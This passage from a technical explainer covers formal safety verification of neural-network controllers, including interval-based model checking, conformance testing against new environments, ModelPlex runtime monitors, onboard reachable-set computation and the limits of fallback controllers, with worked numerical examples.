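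2. A program called a model checker finds the lowest probability of success that any choice within these intervals allows. If a harmful estimate has a probability between 1% and 3% and the system passes through five such states, the checker uses 3% each time, so the probability of avoiding all five is 0.97⁵, or about 86%.
3. They collect data in the new environment and calculate how probable it is that the new frequencies lie inside the old intervals.

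The third step uses Bayesian statistics. For each cell, it first treats all combinations of frequencies as equally plausible, then updates this assumption with the counts from the new environment. Suppose 5 of 100 original images led to a large error, which gives an interval from 1.6 to 11.3%. If the new environment also produces 5 large errors in 100 images, the probability that its true rate lies inside the interval is about 97%. With 20 errors, the probability falls below 1%. With no errors, it is only about 19%, even though the new environment is then probably safer, because the result measures how well the old model fits the new environment rather than how dangerous that environment is.

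The guarantee has one probability inside another:

Pr[ Pr(a run in the new environment succeeds) ≥ 1 − β ] ≥ 1 − γ

The inner probability is the chance that a run succeeds, which the model checker shows is at least 1 − β. The outer probability is our degree of belief that the environment fits the model, given the new data. With β = 0.01 and γ = 0.2, we can be at least 80% sure that at least 99% of runs succeed. In the remaining 20% of cases the model does not apply, so the overall probability of success could be as low as 0.8 × 0.99, or about 79%. A similar statement holds for the original environment if we replace γ with α, where 1 − α is the confidence level of the intervals.

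The main test case was a car in a valley that has to build up momentum to reach the top of a hill within 200 time steps. One network estimates the car's position from noisy images, and another chooses to push left, push right or do nothing. Peper and colleagues collected 100 position estimates in each of 1,008 cells. The model checker proved a success probability of at least 0.9991 from two starting states, but in both the car is already climbing fast enough that it would reach the goal in three or four steps.

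Peper and colleagues checked the car's model against new data only in the unchanged environment, using 50 runs. For changed environments, they used a simpler simulated task, in which an agent moves to a target whose position it can only estimate. They shifted these estimates by a fixed amount and collected 1,000 runs per data set.

| Environment | Data sets | Runs that succeeded | Median probability that a cell fits the model |
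|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 4 | 100% | 0.65 to 0.78 |
| Estimates shifted by 2.45 to 3.00 units | 10 | 2.5 to 50.5% | 0.0000 |

The method separated the two groups perfectly, but the test was easy. The agent has to come within 2 units of the target, and every shift was larger than that. Peper and colleagues left out smaller shifts because they could not be certain whether those environments still fitted the model. Engineers would most need the answer in these intermediate cases.

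The figures in the last column also cannot be used as 1 − γ in the guarantee, because the guarantee requires every cell to fit at once. The task has 576 cells, and if just two independent cells each fit with probability 0.78, the probability that both fit is 0.61. The median is a poor guide to this joint probability, and even the lowest cell probability is only an upper limit on it. Peper and colleagues chose the median because cells with little data would otherwise dominate the result, and they claim the theoretical guarantee only for their most conservative method.

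The confidence level 1 − α has a similar problem, because it applies to each cell separately and not to all the cells together. The published algorithm divides the permitted error among the possible estimates in a cell but not among the cells, so with 1,008 cells at 95% confidence each, some intervals probably miss their true values.

### When a wider model proves too little

A measurement outside the predicted sets is a reason to widen the model, but a wider model is harder to prove safe. In the halving loop, a bound of w on the disturbance keeps the state within 2w. If states beyond 0.22 are unsafe, the proof succeeds with w = 0.1 but fails with w = 0.12, the value needed to reproduce the three measurements step by step. In the contact experiment, adding the run at 0.25 m/s raised the allowance for errors in the measured force from about ±154 to ±240 N, which leaves much less room below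 the 300 N safety limit that Tang and Althoff use as an example.

Peper and colleagues found the same conflict when they varied the confidence level. Wider intervals make it more likely that an environment fits the model, but they also add worse cases to those the model checker must cover. In the simulated task, halving the cell width from 1 unit to 0.5 raised the guaranteed success probability from 0.036 to 0.9998 and lowered the median fit from 0.46 to 0.41. Elsewhere the paper reports guarantees of 0.69 to 0.84 for the smaller cells, so the direction of the change is more reliable than the exact values.

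A better description of the plant can cover the same data with smaller sets. For the third joint of the robot arm, adding the observer and the delay made the predicted sets about 15 times smaller. Modelling the uncertainty where it arises also helps. Suppose the halving loop's actuator delivers only 80% of each command, so the next state is 0.6x rather than 0.5x. A model of the form 0.5x + d needs a disturbance d of up to 1 to cover states up to 10, and the proof then shows only that the state approaches the range from −2 to 2. If the model instead assumes that the actuator delivers between 80 and 100% of each command, the next state lies between 0.5x and 0.6x, and the proof shows that the state goes to zero. The method of Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff allows such structured uncertainties.

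Engineers can also narrow the claim, for example by limiting the contact robot to 0.2 m/s, so that the model does not have to cover the tilting mount. Discarding the measurements that don't fit is much riskier. Liu and colleagues mention earlier robotics work that excluded outliers. Excluding them is harmless if faulty recording equipment caused them, but otherwise the discarded data show the behaviour that the model is missing.

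## Checking the assumptions while the system runs

A safety proof applies to a journey only if its assumptions hold on that journey. A runtime monitor is a program that checks those assumptions while the system operates. Three hundred test runs without a violation put an upper bound on how often the model is likely to fail on similar journeys, but they cannot show whether the road is icy this morning, a brake is worn or the camera has been knocked out of position.

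A monitor that checks only the safety condition, such as a positive gap between two cars, raises an alarm only once the cars have collided. Monitoring an invariant set can be just as late. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) gives the example of a water tank whose proof uses the invariant that the level lies between zero and the maximum. A monitor for this invariant raises no alarm until the tank overflows. The ModelPlex method instead checks whether the proved model allows each observed step, so it can detect a departure from the model long before the state becomes dangerous.

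### From the proof to a check

ModelPlex starts from a model in differential dynamic logic and a proof that all the model's runs are safe. Its monitor checks whether at least one of these runs leads from the previous state x to the current state x⁺. If one does at every step, the observed run is a run of the model, so the proof covers it.

A vehicle could hardly settle this directly within a control cycle, because the model contains a loop, free choices and differential equations. A theorem prover therefore simplifies the condition in advance:

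1. It replaces the loop with a single pass, since the monitor repeats the check after every pass.
2. It turns each free choice into "there is a value such that …".
3. It replaces the differential equations with their solution.
4. It eliminates the phrases "there is a value", which leaves plain arithmetic on x and x⁺.

For the halving loop x⁺ = 0.5x + d with |d| ≤ 0.1, the condition is that there is a d between −0.1 and 0.1 with x⁺ = 0.5x + d. The only candidate is d = x⁺ − 0.5x, so the check becomes

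|x⁺ − 0.5x| ≤ 0.1.

In the water tank, the controller chooses an inflow f between −1 and 1 litre per second (negative values drain the tank) and decides again after at most ε seconds. It must not choose an inflow that could exceed the maximum level m before then. If t⁺ is the time since the last decision, the finished check is

−1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε

x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺

x ≥ 0, x⁺ ≥ 0, 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε.

The first line tests the controller's choice, the second tests the physics, and the third tests the timing and rules out negative levels. Mitsch and Platzer point out that a person could easily get such a check wrong. Writing t⁺ = 0, for example, would raise an alarm at every step that takes any time, but someone might write it because the model sets its clock to zero before the water starts to flow.

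During operation, the vehicle only inserts numbers into the finished formula. ModelPlex does this with interval arithmetic, so rounding can cause a false alarm but cannot cause a missed violation. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) also generates verified executable code for the controller and its monitors. Only the physical environment can then differ from what the proof assumes, and the monitors check it at runtime.

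### What happens in each control cycle

The measurements 0.56, 0.40 and 0.26, from a start at 1, passed the offline conformance test. The monitor starts again from each measurement, so it gets 0.06, 0.12 and 0.06 for |x⁺ − 0.5x| and raises an alarm at the second step.

An alarm after the step may still come too late. If states beyond 0.24 are unsafe, a disturbance of 0.16 moves the state from 0.2 to 0.26, and the check fails only when the state is already unsafe. ModelPlex therefore uses three monitors, two of which act before the command reaches the actuators:

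- the controller monitor checks that the model allows this command in this state;
- the prediction monitor checks that the command keeps the system safe until the next cycle, even if the plant deviates from the model by a stated amount;
- the model monitor checks, after the next reading, that the model could have made the observed step.

In the example, suppose the prediction monitor allows for disturbances of up to 0.16. The ordinary command u = −0.5x can then lead to a next state as large as 0.5|x| + 0.16, which is within 0.24 only if |x| ≤ 0.16. At x = 0.2 the monitor rejects the command, and a fallback controller applies u = −x instead. This cancels the current state, so the next one is at most 0.16 in size.

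The fallback keeps the state safe against disturbances of up to 0.24, but no command can guarantee safety against larger ones. Mitsch and Platzer prove their guarantee only for deviations within a known bound. Without a bound, the state could become unsafe and then safe again between two measurements, and the monitors could trigger the fallback only as early as the measurements allow.

A fallback can be unnecessarily drastic when a network ranks several actions. Suppose a network gives acceleration a probability of 0.6, coasting 0.3 and braking 0.1, and the proof permits only coasting and braking. A fallback would brake. Prebet and colleagues describe an alternative called shielding, which picks the most probable permitted action, in this case coasting.

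### How closely the model has to fit

If the model of the halving loop had no disturbance, the check would be x⁺ = 0.5x, and almost every real step would fail it. Mitsch and Platzer say that monitors for exact models are safe but likely to switch to the fallback rather often. They therefore include the expected errors in the model before proving it safe. In their water tank model, they allow for sensor error, a clock that runs slow and a flow greater than the one commanded.

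These allowances restrict the controller. Suppose the sensor shows room for another 0.5 litres and the next decision is one second away. The exact model permits an inflow of up to 0.5 litres per second. If the sensor can be wrong by 0.05 litres, the clock can run 2% slow and the flow can be 10% too strong, the limit drops to about 0.4 litres per second.

The largest test of this approach on a learned controller had the opposite problem, a model that was too simple. *Formally Verified Safety Net for Waypoint Navigation Neural Network Controllers* describes a network that steers an off-road military vehicle between waypoints. Kopylov, Mitsch and colleagues proved which commands keep the next waypoint within reach and used ModelPlex to derive a safety net from the proof. The proof took several months. It treats the vehicle as a point on flat ground with steering that responds instantly.

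In a simple simulator with assumptions similar to the proof's, an early network reached more than 99% of randomly chosen waypoints that were reachable according to the proof, and the safety net worked. The real vehicle responded more slowly and less accurately than the simulated one. Kopylov and colleagues retrained the network in a more realistic simulator, and the new version drove well according to the team evaluating it. Checking the formula takes almost no computing time, but the researchers could not use the safety net on the real vehicle because the vehicle's behaviour was too far from the proved model.

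They also had to revise their definition of a safe state, because the first version was so strict that it rejected too many of the waypoints from the vehicle's planner.

### Computing reachable sets on board

Some facts, such as the position of an obstacle, become known only during the journey. An onboard verifier can then compute the reachable set for the next few moments from the current state. This is partly easier than offline analysis because the starting set is tiny, but the result has to be ready before the next decision.

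Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Runtime Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled System* with a simulated TurtleBot, a small wheeled research robot. A network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons had learned a left turn from 100 obstacle-free demonstrations. The researchers then placed obstacles of random size in the robot's path. Every 0.2 s, the verifier POLAR-Express computed the reachable set, meaning the positions the robot could reach over the next ten steps under the network's control. If this set overlapped an obstacle, a backup controller took over and steered the robot around it at a constant distance. The verifier kept computing the network's reachable set from each new position, and the network regained control as soon as that set was clear of obstacles.

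The robot got past single and multiple obstacles this way. POLAR-Express uses Taylor models, and with ten steps its average computing time stayed below the 0.2 s limit only for polynomials of up to third degree. Individual cycles could still take longer. At its top speed of 0.22 m/s, the robot moves only 4.4 cm in 0.2 s, whereas a car at 30 m/s moves 6 m.

Looking further ahead gives earlier warnings, but it takes more computation and the sets grow. An inconclusive overlap found offline takes an engineer time to resolve, while a robot that finds one on board has to treat it as a danger and switch controllers.

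| Steps ahead | Time under the backup controller | Share of the run |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21.0 s | 27.0% |
| 15 | 22.4 s | 27.9% |
| 20 | 25.2 s | 30.6% |
| 30 | 29.0 s | 32.5% |

These figures put the whole run at about 78 s with ten steps and about 89 s with thirty. The verifier updated its sets less often with thirty steps. A short companion paper by Yang, Zhan and colleagues, in *POLAR-Express*, describes the study with the thirty-step setting and lists systems with many state variables as a remaining challenge.

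Too short a look-ahead is dangerous because the backup controller needs time to act. The car that closes on another at 10 m/s needs a gap of 10 m to brake. If its verifier looks one second ahead, a gap of 10.1 m passes the check. At the next check, 0.2 s later, the gap is 8.1 m and the alarm comes too late. The verifier has to look at least 1.2 s ahead, or 1.4 s if each computation takes 0.2 s. A control envelope avoids this problem because its formula includes the braking distance.

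The TurtleBot's verifier does not test its assumptions. It starts from a single estimated position and uses equations that include no disturbance, so the sets it computes do not account for wheel slip or a position error of a few centimetres. A check on each step, like ModelPlex's, could run alongside the verifier to detect such deviations.

### When no single step can break the assumption

Some assumptions concern probabilities. For example, a proof for a braking car might assume that its detector misses an obstacle in at most 15% of frames. Five misses in a row would be unlikely under this assumption but would not disprove it, so a monitor can only estimate how strongly recent observations support the assumption.

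A simple monitor of this kind counts the misses in each block of 20 frames, which lasts two seconds at ten frames a second. The table shows how the monitor performs at three alarm thresholds if frames are independent. An alarm is false if the miss rate is still 15%. The last two columns apply after the rate has doubled to 30%.

| Misses in 20 frames that trigger an alarm | False alarms per hour | Chance of an alarm in one block | Average time to an alarm |
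|---|---|---|---|
| 6 or more | 121 | 58% | 3.4 s |
| 8 or more | 11 | 23% | 9 s |
| 10 or more | 0.4 | 5% | 42 s |

No threshold gives both few false alarms and a quick response. A car approaching an obstacle at 20 m/s from 50 m away reaches it in 2.5 s, so even the most sensitive setting is too slow on average. If glare causes misses to cluster, false alarms also become more frequent. Longer blocks separate the two rates better but take more time. Confidence estimates therefore suit gradual changes, such as dirt on a lens or falling light, where the car can slow down well before it meets an obstacle.

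To count missed obstacles, such a monitor also needs another source, such as a second sensor or a later frame, to confirm which frames contained an obstacle.

### Errors that the sensors hide

Every check so far uses measured values. Suppose the sensor in the halving loop always reads 0.3 too high. The controller brings the reading close to zero, so the true state settles around −0.3, beyond the safe limit of 0.24. The monitor raises no alarm because the constant error cancels between successive readings, which still satisfy y⁺ = 0.5y + d, as the model predicts. Detecting the error requires an independent measurement.

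Sensor errors that vary between readings do show up in the check, but they make it less precise. If each reading can be wrong by up to 0.02, then y⁺ − 0.5y can differ from the true disturbance by up to 0.04. To avoid false alarms, the engineer has to raise the limit from 0.1 to 0.14. A true disturbance of 0.18 can then pass unnoticed if the sensor errors offset 0.04 of it. The proof therefore has to cover disturbances of up to 0.18, even though the engineer expects none above 0.1.

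Faulty readings can be hard to recognise, as the racing car of Ivanov and colleagues shows. A reflection can make a ray's measured distance jump by several metres between two scans, although the car moves at most 24 cm in that time. A monitor that treated such jumps as faults could also flag correct readings, because the distance also jumps when a ray slips past the edge of a corner and reaches a wall further away. The faults caused the most trouble near corners, where these correct jumps occur.

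### What still holds after an alarm

The original proof covers the observed run up to the last accepted step, because up to then it was a run of the model. When the alarm is raised, the state is still safe if the prediction monitor accepted the last command and the deviation stayed within its bound. After that, safety depends on the fallback controller, which needs its own proof. Yang and colleagues assume that their backup controller is safe without proving it.

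A proof for the fallback is useful only if it also holds under the conditions that caused the alarm. Full braking is a good response to a car that cuts in, but it may not achieve the assumed deceleration if ice caused the alarm. In the halving loop, the fallback u = −x works well against large disturbances. But if commands take effect one step late, it causes the endless oscillation described earlier, which the original command avoids. A badly timed series of small disturbances can then drive the state past any limit.

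After an alarm, the original proof applies again if the current state still lies in the invariant set, and it then covers all further steps that pass the check. In the example with the measurements 0.56, 0.40 and 0.26, the state after the alarm is 0.40, which lies in the invariant set [−1, 1]. For a proof with a fixed horizon, the state has to lie in the set computed for that moment.

Returning control as soon as this is true can still be unwise, because the cause of the violation may persist. Mitsch and Platzer take frequent violations as a sign that engineers should revise the model. Switching back and forth also needs its own safety argument, because two controllers that are each safe alone can be unsafe when the system alternates between them, unless both preserve the same invariant set. Yang and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in their switching rule, which allows the backup controller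 to take the robot into states from which the network cannot recover.
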